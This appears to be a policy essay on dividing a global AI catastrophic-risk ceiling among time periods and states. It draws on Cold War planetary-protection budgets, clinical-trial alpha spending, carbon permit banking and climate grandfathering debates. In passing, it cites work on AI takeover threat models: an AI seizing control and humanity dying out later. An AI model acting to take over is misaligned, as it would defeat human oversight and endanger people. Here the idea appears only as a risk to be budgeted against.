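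NASA paid for an analysis by Schalkowsky, an Exotech consultant. In *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities* (1966), he multiplied three numbers. The first was a 1 in 100 chance that microbes would come off the craft alive in Venus's atmosphere, and the second was a 1 in 10 chance that they would then grow. He acknowledged that there was little basis for the second. The third depended on what the Soviet engineers had done and on what had reached the planet.

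For the upper estimate, Schalkowsky assumed that both the unsterilised main craft and the capsule had entered the atmosphere. He counted the main craft as 1, since its arrival was certain in this case, and added 0.5 for the chance that it had recontaminated the capsule:

0.01 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.0015

That is 1.5 in 1,000, 50% more than the allowance for the whole world's exploration of Venus. The sum counts overlapping outcomes twice, but correcting for this would still leave none of the allowance unused, because the main craft alone accounts for 1 in 1,000, the entire allowance.

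For the lower estimate, he assumed that the main craft had flown past and only the capsule had entered. This reduced the third number to about 0.05 and the result to 5 in 100,000, a twentieth of the world's allowance. Even this was too high for one of many flights, because NASA was planning for 100 missions, and 100 with this risk would have added up to 5 in 1,000, five times the allowance.

Both estimates were low mainly because Venus seemed hostile to life, not because of Soviet precautions. Schalkowsky concluded that Venus 3 had probably not contaminated the planet, so quarantine was still worthwhile. But Schalkowsky also concluded that the Soviet procedures were inconsistent with the goals NASA supported.

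His answer depended heavily on the figure he used for the chance of growth. In 1962 L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had estimated the chance of a microbe finding suitable conditions on Venus at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times lower than his figure. With Jaffe's estimate, the upper estimate for the flight falls from 150% of the world's allowance to 1.5%. Two analysts at the same agency could have agreed about what the spacecraft had done and still disagreed about whether it had used almost none of the allowance or all of it.

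COSPAR's rules provided no obvious way to handle the upper estimate. If Venus 3 had used the whole allowance, any later flight to Venus would have exceeded the ceiling, and the United States would have lost its share through another country's conduct. The two powers had equal national shares, with no deduction for Venus 3.

### The dispute over matching Soviet practice

Some American scientists thought that the United States should respond by relaxing its own rules. Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967), in *Planetary Contamination II*, argued that no amount of American care could bring the probability of contamination below the level that Soviet flights had already created, or soon would. The United States could only avoid raising that probability much further. They argued that stricter rules would make American missions more expensive and complicated without making the planets noticeably safer.

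They suggested limiting the total US contribution to some fraction of the total past and future Soviet contribution. They also wanted to press the Soviet Union for details of Venus 3 and of Zond 2, which might have hit Mars. If the Soviets did not provide them, they saw no logical alternative to giving American engineers more freedom, including to sterilise with gas instead of heat where necessary. They compared the problem to fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests, where one country's policy also has to reflect what others do.

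The argument includes only the marginal risk of American flights. Precautions do lose some of their value once a planet may already be contaminated, but only in proportion to the probability that it is. Suppose there was a 1% chance, ten times the ceiling, that Soviet flights had contaminated Mars. Mars would still have a 99% chance of being clean, so American precautions would keep 99% of their value.

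Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg made this point in their reply. Knowledge of Soviet flights could justify a proportionate reduction in American efforts, they wrote, but that meant only a small change in policy. By contrast, linking the US contribution to the Soviet one would have increased the American allowance with every careless Soviet flight. If the Soviet contribution was 1% and the United States allowed itself a tenth of that, it could use 0.1%, the entire world ceiling.

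Sagan and colleagues compared Mars to a forest dry enough to burn. One person throwing in a lighted match does not entitle the people behind to throw in many more, especially if they are looking for the driest spots, because the first match may go out and a later one may start a fire. The United States would send its landers to the warmest and wettest places it could find, where microbes had the best chance, whereas Zond 2, if it hit Mars at all, had probably come down somewhere ordinary. Sagan and colleagues added that quarantine was meant to prevent even one microbe from multiplying, and was "not an immigration policy" that admits a certain number.

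They also expected American restraint to influence the Soviet Union, since it might make Soviet scientists more careful. The United States could help by publishing its methods or even supplying batteries that could withstand sterilisation. NASA's directive of September 1967 kept the strict limit of 1 in 1,000, and NASA later sterilised the Viking landers with heat, at considerable expense. One Viking manager recalled that the requirements had meant developing every component anew.

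The American example's effect on Soviet practice is harder to judge. In 1959 a Soviet scientist told Sagan only that the sterilisation methods were familiar to any manufacturer of canned food. At a COSPAR meeting in 1972, another Soviet scientist, V. I. Vashkov, described clean rooms, heat or radiation for individual parts, and six hours in sterilising gas for the whole lander. Hall thought Vashkov answered questions frankly, and Vashkov's account matched published Soviet papers. But his description of methods did not amount to an estimate of risk. The United States also kept secrets, because some of its best research on killing microbes came from the army's biological warfare laboratories.

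### Estimates that could not support the budget

The weakest figure in the formula was P(g), the chance that a microbe would grow. According to the National Academies, estimates published between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude. An allowance of one microbe under the highest estimate would have become ten billion under the lowest. *Analysis of Planetary Quarantine Requirements* (Schalkowsky and Cooley, 1966) called the inputs to its version of the calculation "judgment factors".

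Harrison and North found another problem with how NASA combined the figures. The formula treats the fate of each microbe as independent, but if Mars has no liquid water, they will all fail to grow for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars is hospitable to every microbe from Earth, and otherwise it is hospitable to none. For a craft that releases 1,000 microbes, the formula gives a contamination risk of 10%, but the true risk is 1 in 10,000.

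Harrison and North thought that reality lay between these extremes. The same common cause would also have linked different countries' flights, since a planet that killed all the microbes on American spacecraft would probably have killed those on Soviet spacecraft too. Adding up national shares was therefore a cautious method that could overstate the total risk by a very large factor, and nobody could tell how large without knowing more about Mars.

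Harrison and North also doubted that experts could judge such small probabilities directly. The chance of being dealt a royal flush in five-card poker is about 1.5 in a million. A scientist who puts an event at 1 in a million should therefore prefer to bet on the royal flush, but many people who give such estimates might not. Harrison and North recommended breaking a rare event into a series of steps, each likely enough for an expert to have some feel for its probability.

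If COSPAR had meant only the number from the formula, they wrote, NASA's procedures were fine. But that number would then be just one possible index of danger, with no special meaning beyond its place in an international agreement. An index can still be useful to negotiators because they can apply the same calculation to every country, but they could not tell from it whether the remaining danger was really below 1 in 1,000.

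### From a budget to categories

Two Viking spacecraft reached Mars in 1976 and sent back the first detailed measurements from its surface. In 1978 the US National Research Council used these measurements to drastically lower the estimates of P(g). The new estimates were less than 1 in 10 billion on the surface away from the poles, 1 in 100 million below ground, and 1 in 10 million at the polar caps.

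The council's figures greatly changed the sterilisation requirements. Before heat treatment, a Viking lander could carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. At 1 in 10 billion per spore, the risk would have been about 3 in 100,000 even if every spore had got out alive, less than a third of the limit for each Viking flight. The same calculation for the polar caps gives 3%. NASA could now justify skipping sterilisation for a landing in one place but not another, using figures that, according to the National Academies, the council had arrived at subjectively.

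In *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981) argued for replacing the system. They criticised its uncertain inputs, especially the probability of growth, and the way each mission's limit depended on the predicted number of later flights. The new growth estimates for the outer planets were so low that the rules no longer required any precautions for missions there, yet COSPAR and the Space Science Board still implied that engineers should at least use clean rooms. NASA had responded by adding requirements case by case. Each new project had to negotiate its own requirements and parameter values, and projects frequently asked the responsible officer for waivers.

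Barengoltz and colleagues proposed five categories based on the target and the type of mission. The first covered places of no biological interest and had no requirements. The second required only documentation. The third mostly covered flybys and orbiters at places such as Mars, and required careful trajectories and clean assembly. The fourth covered landers, which also needed microbe counts and sometimes partial sterilisation. The fifth covered missions returning to Earth. NASA proposed the categories to COSPAR in 1982, and COSPAR adopted them in 1984.

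As Tennen observes, the new guidelines removed the overall limit on the probability of contamination. That left no total to divide into national shares. An engineer could look up a mission's requirements by its category, without forecasting anyone's future flights. But any number of missions could meet the rules for their category, and no rule limited their combined risk.

Later rules kept some numerical limits. A Mars lander that was not looking for life could carry up to 300,000 surface spores, while one that was looking for life usually had to get down to 30. A limit on spores is easier to check than a limit on probability, but the National Academies point out that it still implies some value for P(g), because there is no other way to get from a number of spores to an acceptable risk.

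### Why AI would be a harder case

The American half of the system worked administratively. One official divided the national share, kept an account of past flights and reallocated whatever part of the share those flights had not used. An AI agreement could copy all of this, but the conditions that made it workable were unusual.

Only two states' shares mattered, and government programmes, not private companies, ran the flights. COSPAR's requirements were not legally binding. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds but does not define it, and IDA, an American research institute, describes following COSPAR's policy as an accepted way to meet that obligation. The voluntary limit was easier to keep because neither side could gain much by ignoring it. Less sterilisation would have made missions cheaper and perhaps more reliable, but a country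 that contaminated Mars would also have spoiled the planet for study by its own biologists. An AI developer that exceeded its share, by contrast, could win a market or give its government a military advantage.

The harm at stake was also mostly scientific. If an estimate was wrong by a factor of 100, researchers might lose the chance to study another planet in its natural state, but nobody was likely to die. Governments could therefore leave the arithmetic to scientists who disagreed about it. They would worry more about a hundredfold disagreement over the chance of a disaster on Earth, particularly if a rival's scientists had produced the lower figure.

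Finally, estimates of the contamination risk fell after Viking made Mars look less hospitable, so COSPAR could abolish the shares without making any country give up a flight. Estimates of AI risk could rise as systems become more capable. Debits would then grow, and some holders would run out and ask for more when the others had least to spare.

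## Dividing the ceiling over time

A cumulative budget lets holders choose when to use their shares, so they can run out early. The world's 0.1% limit covers the whole 20 years, and holders may use most of it in the first three. An annual budget prevents this by setting a separate global limit of about 0.005% for each year.

Over 20 years the two come to the same total. The cumulative budget then ends, and governments have to negotiate another. An annual limit can simply stay in force, and the total keeps growing:

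| Time at 0.005% a year | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.1% |
| 100 years | 0.5% |
| 1,000 years | 4.9% |
| 10,000 years | 39% |

An annual limit with no end date controls the rate of risk but not the total, because any constant rate above zero makes a catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period.

### Whether risk builds up as carbon does

Carbon budgets are cumulative because carbon dioxide emitted in 2027 will still be warming the planet in 2047. Most risks don't persist in this way. If a developer runs a dangerous experiment in 2027 and nothing goes wrong, the experiment poses no threat in 2047. Risk accumulates only in the sense that, judged from the start, a longer period is more likely to include a catastrophe. A cumulative risk budget makes sense if people care whether a catastrophe happens at all during the period, but there is no lasting physical effect that makes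 it necessary, as there is for carbon.

Some AI risks do persist. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies. Growiec and Prettner also consider cases in which AI takes over and humanity dies out only later, for instance once the AI gains a new ability.

Persistent risks fit badly into an annual budget. Suppose a published model creates a risk of 0.001% a year for as long as people have copies. It uses up a fifth of the world's limit every year, even after the developer goes out of business. Five such models would use up the whole annual limit permanently.

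Under a cumulative budget, assessors could deduct 0.02% on the day of publication to cover the risk for all 20 years. But they would then deduct only 0.001% for a model published in the final year, although it would be dangerous for just as long. To stop developers from waiting until the end of the period to publish the models whose risks last longest, assessors would have to deduct each model's whole lifetime risk, including the risk after the period ends.

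### Whether survived risk counts as spent

Suppose that after five years holders have used 0.05%, half the ceiling, without a catastrophe. One government thinks 0.05% is left for the remaining 15 years. Another thinks the danger has passed and the full 0.1% is available again.

The first government can point to the original promise, which was that the chance of a catastrophe over 20 years would stay below 0.1%. Using 0.05% and then another 0.1% brings the total, judged from the start, to about 0.15%. If governments reset the budget every five years and holders use all of it each time, the total is

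1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4%

or four times what they promised. Anyone who knew in advance about the resets would have known that the real ceiling was 0.4%.

The second government can reply that decisions made now can change only future risk. Suppose holders have used the full 0.1% by year ten, and a developer then proposes a medical system that would save many lives at a risk of 0.001%. The original budget forbids the system, though it could have allowed the same system, with the same danger ahead, if holders had used none of the budget in the first ten years.

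Medical statisticians do count a risk as spent even when nothing goes wrong. A trial of a useless treatment can still produce a positive result by luck, and researchers usually limit the chance of this to 5%, which they call alpha. Many also want to look at the data before the end, to stop early if the treatment clearly works, but each look adds another chance of a false positive. An article on lupus trials, *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier*, compares alpha to $5 in a bank account. Researchers might spend $1 at each of three early looks and $2 at the end, and they do not get the dollar back if a look produces no false positive.

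Researchers who allowed themselves a fresh 5% at each of the four looks would, according to the article, run a false-positive risk of about 20%, which is the union bound. Because later looks reuse the data from earlier ones, the true risk for evenly spaced looks is nearer 13%, still far more than 5%. Alpha spending works because the 5% limit covers the whole trial. But each new trial starts with a new 5%, and medicine as a whole has no limit on its total number of false positives.

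### Past harm and past danger

Philosophers have debated a similar question about war. Suppose a just cause is important enough to justify killing up to 1,000 innocent people as a side effect. An army has already killed 1,000 without success, but now has good evidence that it can succeed with another 500 such deaths. McMahan's *Proportionality and Time* (2015) compares two answers. On the Quota View, the army has used up its allowance and must stop, even if success would involve only one more death. On the Prospective View, only future deaths count, so the army may continue. McMahan finds the Quota View intuitively attractive but defends the Prospective View.

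Seth Lazar, in *Moral Sunk Costs*, thinks the Prospective View and the Quota View are both too extreme. He imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people. Pulling a lever gives a 50% chance of stopping the trolley safely. Otherwise the trolley kills one person on a loop of track and comes round again, with a new person on the loop. If the first pull is justified, then on the Prospective View so is the hundredth, after 99 deaths. The Quota View forbids a second pull after one death, even if the chance of stopping the trolley safely has risen to 99.9%.

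Lazar's alternative, the Discount View, is that past costs gradually weaken the reasons for pursuing a goal, though never below a certain minimum. That minimum is a problem for a risk budget because small enough risks would always be permissible, and enough of them add up to any total. *Limited Aggregation and Risk* discusses the same difficulty with everyday risks. One person may drive to the shops for popcorn despite a tiny chance of killing someone, but if enough people do so for long enough, one of them is sure to kill somebody.

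A simpler compromise would be to deduct only part of each survived risk from the budget. If governments deducted half, holders who always used everything available would get 0.1% in the first five years, 0.05% in the next five and 0.025% in the five after that, and the total would never exceed 0.2%. In general, deducting a fraction x limits the total to the ceiling divided by x. A reset deducts nothing, so x is zero and the total has no limit.

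The debate about war does not settle how much to deduct, because people have died in McMahan's and Lazar's cases. When a risked catastrophe does not happen, nobody dies, so even the Quota View, taken literally, would deduct nothing from the budget. Some philosophers hold that exposing people to danger can matter morally even if they escape unharmed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists this among the ideas that standard decision theory may struggle to accommodate. That might entitle the people who were exposed to compensation, but it would not show that anyone should face less risk in future.

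A better reason for counting survived risk is that any holder expecting a reset would do best to use up its share beforehand. Suppose two countries each have a share of 0.02%, and over five years one uses all of it and the other uses none. After a reset both have 0.02% again, so the first country can use 0.04% in total, while the second has gained nothing by its restraint.

Governments should therefore keep counting past risk against the ceiling for as long as the agreement runs, even if no catastrophe followed. If they decided that a new system was worth more risk than they had planned for, they would have to raise the ceiling openly, for example from 0.1% to 0.15%, rather than restart the count under the same ceiling.

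### What survival reveals about the danger

Five years without a catastrophe might also suggest that AI is less dangerous than assessors thought. This argument is separate from the one for a reset. McMahan, who thinks past harms should generally be ignored, accepts that the past is evidence about the future.

However, at the levels of risk a budget would allow, years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that an activity is safe. Suppose assessors think an activity is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a risk of 0.02% a year. Their average estimate is 0.01% a year, enough to use up half the ceiling in five years. Even if the activity does carry the risk, it has a 99.9% chance of causing no catastrophe in those five years. Five safe years should therefore lower the estimate only from 0.01% to 0.009995%.

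If the risk in the dangerous case were 20% a year instead, five safe years would cut the average estimate from 10% to about 5%. A few safe years lower the estimate a lot only when the risk may have been far above the ceiling.

Assessors can learn much more from tests, near misses and research, as happened with the Viking measurements of Mars. If better evidence lowers an estimate, later debits for the same activity should fall too. Correcting earlier debits is harder. If assessors had deducted 0.05% for work they now estimate at 0.01%, a refund of 0.04% would be reasonable. But the same rule would require extra deductions when estimates rose, and a holder that had stayed within its share under the original estimates could have nothing left.

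### The length of the period

A longer period lets holders save their shares for the years when they will be most useful, but it requires governments to bind their successors and to set shares for systems that nobody can yet describe. A shorter period lets governments revise the terms more often, but each renewal also gives them a chance to reset the ceiling. Four five-year agreements add up to the same total as one 20-year agreement with a 0.1% ceiling only if each has a ceiling of 0.025%.

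The period does not have to be a fixed number of years. The National Academies record that some early planners defined the period of Mars exploration by a number of missions or experiments. An AI agreement could last until its members agreed that they could reliably control advanced systems. But without a final date, holders would not know how long their shares had to last.

Another option is a rolling limit, which allows no more than 0.1% in any 20 consecutive years. If holders used it all in the first year, they would have to wait until year 21 for more. The limit has to count past risk as well as planned risk. If governments only checked each year that plans for the next 20 years came to less than 0.1%, holders could use nearly all of it at once, promise to use almost nothing afterwards, and do the same a year later. Current rules for Mars orbiters count only the years after each launch,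 so each new craft has a separate period.

A rolling limit prevents the allowance from resetting within any 20-year period, but debits drop out of the calculation after 20 years. Over a century, it allows a total risk of up to 0.5%, as much as the annual limit does.

### An even or uneven schedule

A cumulative budget can also have a schedule that limits how much holders may have used by each date. Clinical trials provide examples. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes two common rules for a trial with five evenly spaced looks at the data. Pocock's rule requires, at every look, a result that chance would produce less than about 1.6% of the time. Five looks at 1.6% add up to 8%, but the total risk of a false positive is only 5% because the looks share data. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is extremely strict at first and relaxes to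 about 4% at the last look.

The statisticians Lan and DeMets turned these rules into continuous schedules, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out. In the version based on Pocock's rule, the amount that researchers may have spent by the time they have a fraction t of the planned data is

α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where α is the total allowance. With α set to 0.1% and t to the fraction of the 20 years that has passed, the schedules would divide the AI ceiling as follows:

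| Years | Even | Pocock type | O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.025% | 0.036% | almost zero |
| 6–10 | 0.025% | 0.026% | 0.0003% |
| 11–15 | 0.025% | 0.021% | 0.014% |
| 16–20 | 0.025% | 0.017% | 0.086% |

Statisticians are strict early in a trial because results from a few patients are unstable. Early estimates of AI risk may be just as unreliable, and developers may later find safer ways to do the same work. Both are reasons to reserve most of the ceiling for later years. But if very powerful AI arrived in the first five years, the O'Brien–Fleming schedule would effectively ban it. The Pocock schedule would allow more of it but would leave only a sixth of the ceiling for the last five years.

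Ciolino and colleagues recommend setting the plan before a trial begins. In a Brazilian stroke trial that they describe, the researchers set a threshold in advance for each of four looks at the data. The result passed the first threshold, and they stopped enrolling patients after a third of the planned number had joined. Researchers who chose their thresholds after seeing the data could justify stopping whenever they liked the result.

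Lan and DeMets's schedules depend on how much data researchers have gathered, not on the calendar. An AI agreement could likewise release parts of the budget as safety research reached certain milestones. But the method works only if the results so far do not affect when researchers analyze the data. A developer that could choose when its evidence was assessed would pick the moment when the evidence looked best.

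### Banking and borrowing

An agreement with annual limits also has to specify what happens to any unused part of a holder's share. The European Union had to decide this for its emissions trading system, which requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The first phase ran from 2005 to 2007, and companies could not carry leftover permits into 2008.

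Ifri's *Which lessons have we learned*, a review of that phase, reports that the price of a permit fell from €30 to €10 in April and May 2006, apparently because information leaked that several countries had more spare permits than traders expected. In 2007 the price settled below 20 cents, so a company that cut its emissions saved almost nothing.

The surplus explains much of the fall, and Ifri sees nothing wrong in principle with prices reacting to it. But a spare permit would have kept some value if its owner had been able to use it in 2008. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* presents statistical evidence that French and Polish bans on banking contributed to the low prices. A second econometric study, *Banking and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, concludes that the ban on carrying permits from one period to the next made prices a less efficient signal.

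Expiring risk allowances could do more damage than expiring carbon permits. Suppose a developer has a 0.002% risk allowance left in December and is considering a risky training run. If the allowance expires at the end of the year, the developer loses it by waiting for better safeguards. Banking the allowance would let the developer wait, and the run may then use less of it. Banking within the 20 years cannot raise the total above 0.1%, so there is little reason to forbid it.

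Banking unused risk from one 20-year period into the next is more doubtful. If governments discovered that their first ceiling had been far too generous, they would not want the unused part to loosen the next one. Europe's ban on banking at least kept the first phase's surplus out of the second.

Borrowing also leaves the total unchanged on paper, provided that holders repay. Suppose a country with a share of 0.02% over 20 years, or 0.001% a year, uses ten years' allowance in the first year. It must then take no risk for the next nine years. If the borrowed risk leads to a catastrophe, repayment is worthless. If it does not, the government in year five will be barred from activities that its rivals may still carry out, because of a risk its predecessor took without causing harm, and it will have a strong incentive to seek a reset.

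If that country then defaulted and went back to using 0.001% a year, it would end up with 0.029% instead of 0.02%. Negotiators could limit this by allowing holders to borrow only a year or two ahead and requiring them to give back more than they borrowed. An agreement can safely set much looser limits on banking than on borrowing, because holders that bank have already used less than their share, while borrowers have only promised to do so later.

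### What to leave for later generations

The philosopher Toby Ord recommends "a strict risk budget over our entire future" in a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) quoted in *What is existential security*. He calls this budget a non-renewable resource to be shared out over the generations. It limits existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

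Ord points out that a constant 1% risk of catastrophe each century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.5%. The union bound gives nearly the same answer, at least 90%, because the risks add up to 10%.

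An endless future rules out equal shares, because dividing a fixed total among infinitely many centuries leaves nothing for any of them. Under Ord's schedule, the first century gets a tenth of the total, and each later century gets less than the one before. If the future has an end, equal shares are possible but tiny. *What is existential security* gives the example of a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

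Later generations could reasonably ask why the first should get the largest share of the allowed risk. Part of Ord's answer is the practical point that better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would protect many centuries at once, so the risk could keep falling without ever-greater effort. Humanity may also eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

Unlike oil, a risk budget does not run out when one generation uses it. If the present generation runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and survives, its grandchildren are no closer to one than if it had run none. They could lawfully set themselves a new budget, and they might have inherited better medicine and more wealth from the earlier risks. They would have a much stronger complaint about dangers that persist, such as published models that nobody can recall, because these would take up part of any limit they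 chose. A reserve for later generations should therefore restrict lasting hazards first.

### A short transition or a permanent hazard

Growiec and Prettner list forecasts for AI that could do all economically valuable work better than humans, with arrival dates ranging from 2027 to 2047. If nearly all of the danger falls in the three years around its arrival, an annual budget would allow 0.015% across those years and keep the other 0.085% for years when little of it would be needed. A cumulative budget suits fast progress better because holders could save for the transition.

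Because the forecasts are 20 years apart, negotiators should be wary of any schedule that assumes a date. Banking would let holders wait if the transition came late. If it came early, they could draw on the cumulative total without borrowing from a later agreement. But a holder might use its entire share on a single decision before anyone discovered that the estimate was wrong. Growiec and Prettner argue that there is no room for trial and error in aligning an AI that could take over. Governments could therefore withhold part of each share until assessors had checked their early estimates against new evidence.

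A permanent hazard, such as criminals misusing AI models that anyone can download, needs a different rule. A cumulative budget would eventually run out, and governments would then have to reduce the risk to zero, which they probably couldn't do. An annual limit renews each year, and cutting it by a fixed percentage at regular intervals would keep the total bounded. Starting from 0.005% a year and cutting the limit by a tenth every 20 years would keep the total below 1% however long the hazard lasted. Halving it every 20 years would keep the total below 0.2%.

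An agreement could use both rules. Of the 0.1%, it might set aside 0.08% for the transition, available at any time, and 0.02% for permanent hazards, at 0.001% a year. If the annual limit then fell by a tenth every 20 years, the total risk from permanent hazards would never exceed 0.2%. A single published model with a lasting risk of 0.001% a year would use up the whole annual limit, and would exceed it as soon as the limit fell.

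## Dividing the ceiling among states by present activity

States with large AI industries would probably propose grandfathering. To set shares by present or past activity, negotiators first choose what to count, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or AI chips, and a base year in which to count it. They then divide the ceiling in the same proportions. If aᵢ is state i's activity in the base year, its share is

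C × aᵢ / Σa

where C is the ceiling and Σa is the activity of all states together. A state with a quarter of the world's activity in the base year would get a quarter of the 0.1%, or 0.025%, whatever it did afterwards.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set rich countries' targets as percentages of their 1990 emissions and set no limits for poorer members. Most rich countries had to come down to 92% of their 1990 level, while Australia could rise to 108% and Iceland to 110% (Knight 2012, *What is grandfathering?*). A country that had emitted twice as much as its neighbour in 1990 could therefore go on emitting roughly twice as much.

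Because Kyoto made these exceptions, Knight, a political philosopher, classes it as moderate grandfathering. On the moderate view, past emissions always give a country some claim to future emissions, but other considerations can outweigh that claim. On the strong view, past emissions alone determine a country's share, while on the weak view they only break ties. Much of the dispute over grandfathering arises because critics attack the strong version while governments practise the moderate one.

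### A claim from earlier use

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that people may fence off unowned land if they waste nothing and leave enough, and as good, for everyone else. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens 2011) applies this argument to the atmosphere, which can absorb a certain amount of greenhouse gas without harm. The first English steam engine used a little of that capacity and left nobody in Tuvalu worse off. Others then used it too, some more than others, until it ran short.

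Bovens compares this to a lake with too many fishing boats. When the fish start to run out, most people would set quotas that partly reflected what each fisher had already invested, rather than give everyone in the neighbourhood an equal catch. The European Union similarly considers how much each national economy depends on fishing.

Rich countries kept increasing their emissions long after the harm began, so this defence can cover only part of what they emit. Bovens accepts this and thinks they owe compensation for the later excess, though he also believes that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape before the harm began. He admits that he does not know when the harm began.

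Bovens also rejects fixing the old proportions of emissions for good. If a lake has room for no more pleasure boats and the authorities license only the existing ones, newcomers lose little, because they can take up another hobby or drive to another lake. A country that missed its chance to industrialise loses far more and has no such alternatives. He would therefore start from unequal emission rights and move steadily towards equal ones.

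Knight objects to the starting point too. The first users enjoyed a freedom open to everyone alive at the time, but their successors inherit an atmosphere with nothing left to claim. Bovens concedes that the heirs of a careful owner deserve less credit than the owner did, which makes the claim weaker with each generation but doesn't remove it.

### The cost of changing course

A more familiar defence is that high emitters have come to depend on their emissions. Their power stations burn fossil fuels, and many of their citizens can't get to work without a car. Knight thinks the simple form of this argument fails, because it assumes that each tonne cut hurts a high emitter more than a low one. The opposite is more likely among rich countries, since high emitters have more cheap cuts left to make.

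His own version allocates emissions starting from zero. Two equally well-off countries, one emitting 6 tonnes and the other 3, might have to share 7 tonnes. Once each has 3, the low emitter can carry on as before and has little use for the last tonne. The high emitter has a strong interest in it, because otherwise it must cut its emissions by half instead of a third. The high emitter should therefore get 4 tonnes and the low emitter 3. Strict grandfathering would have given them about 4.7 and 2.3, so the argument supports a much smaller advantage than high emitters had before.

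Grandfathering supports an even weaker claim for a high emitter when the other country is poor. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, suggests that if a poor country shared 10 tonnes with a rich, high-emitting one, the poor country might get 6. If the rich country had low emissions instead, the poor country might get 7. The rich country's past emissions would therefore earn it 4 tonnes rather than 3, which is still the smaller share.

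Emissions trading weakens the argument further. A country with too few emission rights can buy more, or pay for cuts abroad, instead of closing its own factories. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues conclude in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (2025) that, with that option, the cost of domestic cuts no longer justifies grandfathering. Knight had already answered that a high emitter still has to pay for the permits, which leaves it worse off than an equally rich country that never needed them. Whether that is unfair depends on whether its citizens can be blamed for needing to emit so much. Knight doubts they always can, since many acquired their habits before the 1990s, when few people understood the danger.

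### Grandfathering under other names

Simon Caney, one of the philosophers Knight is answering, wrote that grandfathering "seems perverse". Applied strictly across the world, it would deny poor countries the emissions they need to develop. Pelz and colleagues relay a related warning that a country cannot consistently promise everyone a minimum standard of living while using a rule that protects the advantages of the wealthy. Knight replies that moderate grandfathering can put basic needs first and apply only to what remains.

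That answer works only if everyone can see how much weight past emissions carry. *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries in Robiou du Pont* (Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018), which had Caney among its 17 signatories, responded to a study that had rated the EU's climate pledge as more equitable than India's or China's. The study used five approaches to fairness. One was grandfathering, which allowed the EU four times and the United States nine times India's emissions per person. Two others, based on equal shares and on ability to pay, began with grandfathered shares and moved only gradually to their own rules.

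The delay mattered because global emissions have to fall quickly, so countries use much of the remaining budget in the early years. Kartha and colleagues calculated that rules nominally based on something else still allocated nearly half of that budget by grandfathering. An AI agreement could do the same. If it released the 0.1% on a schedule that fell steadily to zero over 20 years, and spent the first ten moving from grandfathered shares to a different rule, it would still allocate about 42% of the budget according to past activity.

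Robiou du Pont, who led the criticised study, has since accepted much of this view. His 2025 paper with Dekker and others shows that any path starting from a country's current emissions rewards it for not having cut them earlier. The reward grows each time researchers update the path, because they start again from the latest emissions. A weak pledge then looks closer to a fair one. When Robiou du Pont and colleagues applied principles of fairness from the first day, the United States, Canada and Australia had allocations below zero before 2035. Those countries would have to make their own cuts and also pay for cuts elsewhere.

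People who reject grandfathering in principle can still let it in by accident. Rajamani and others consider it unfair, but *Climate justice and a fair allocation of national greenhouse gas emissions* finds that their method tends to reward countries with high emissions per person. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, ten of sixteen effort-sharing studies were presented as neutral but relied on a narrow range of ethical views that tended to favour wealthier countries.

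An AI agreement might introduce grandfathering through a clause that looks harmless, such as one that exempts systems already in operation or requires every state to cut its risk by the same percentage. An equal percentage cut leaves each state with the same proportion of the total as before, and an exemption gives the states with the most systems an unwritten share.

### What to count for AI

Computing power is probably the easiest measure to apply. Training the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, and these sit in buildings that use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered data on about 500 large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had roughly 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China 15%. With that as the base, the ceiling would divide as follows:

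| Holder | Part of computing power | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 0.075% |
| China | 15% | 0.015% |
| All other countries together | 10% | 0.010% |

The figures are rough because the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese clusters may be harder to find than American ones. The dataset also assigns machines to the country where they are located, so if an American company built a data centre abroad, the host country would receive the share of the budget even though the company decides what to train there. Counting by owner would avoid this, but the host would then receive no share for a dangerous installation on its soil.

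A chip count is also a poor measure of danger, because the same chips can train a weather model or an AI that designs viruses. Counting frontier systems, the most capable ones, comes closer to the source of the risk, but someone has to decide which systems qualify and when two versions of a model are separate systems. A state that expected a share of the ceiling for each system would want its developers to release many minor variants.

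Revenue has the advantage that companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it would be a poor guide to risk. A popular chatbot might earn billions with little chance of causing a catastrophe, while a military programme or a freely downloadable model could be far more dangerous and earn nothing.

Estimated risk is the measure that matches the ceiling, and it would be the worst one to grandfather. Suppose two states have AI industries of the same size that produce equally useful systems. State A has taken expensive precautions, and its industry carries a 0.05% risk over 20 years. State B has taken few, and its industry carries 0.35%. Together they are at 0.4%, so grandfathering cuts both to a quarter:

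| | State A (careful) | State B (careless) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the agreement | 0.05% | 0.35% |
| Grandfathered share | 0.0125% | 0.0875% |
| Risk with A's precautions | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Surplus or shortfall | −0.0375% | +0.0375% |

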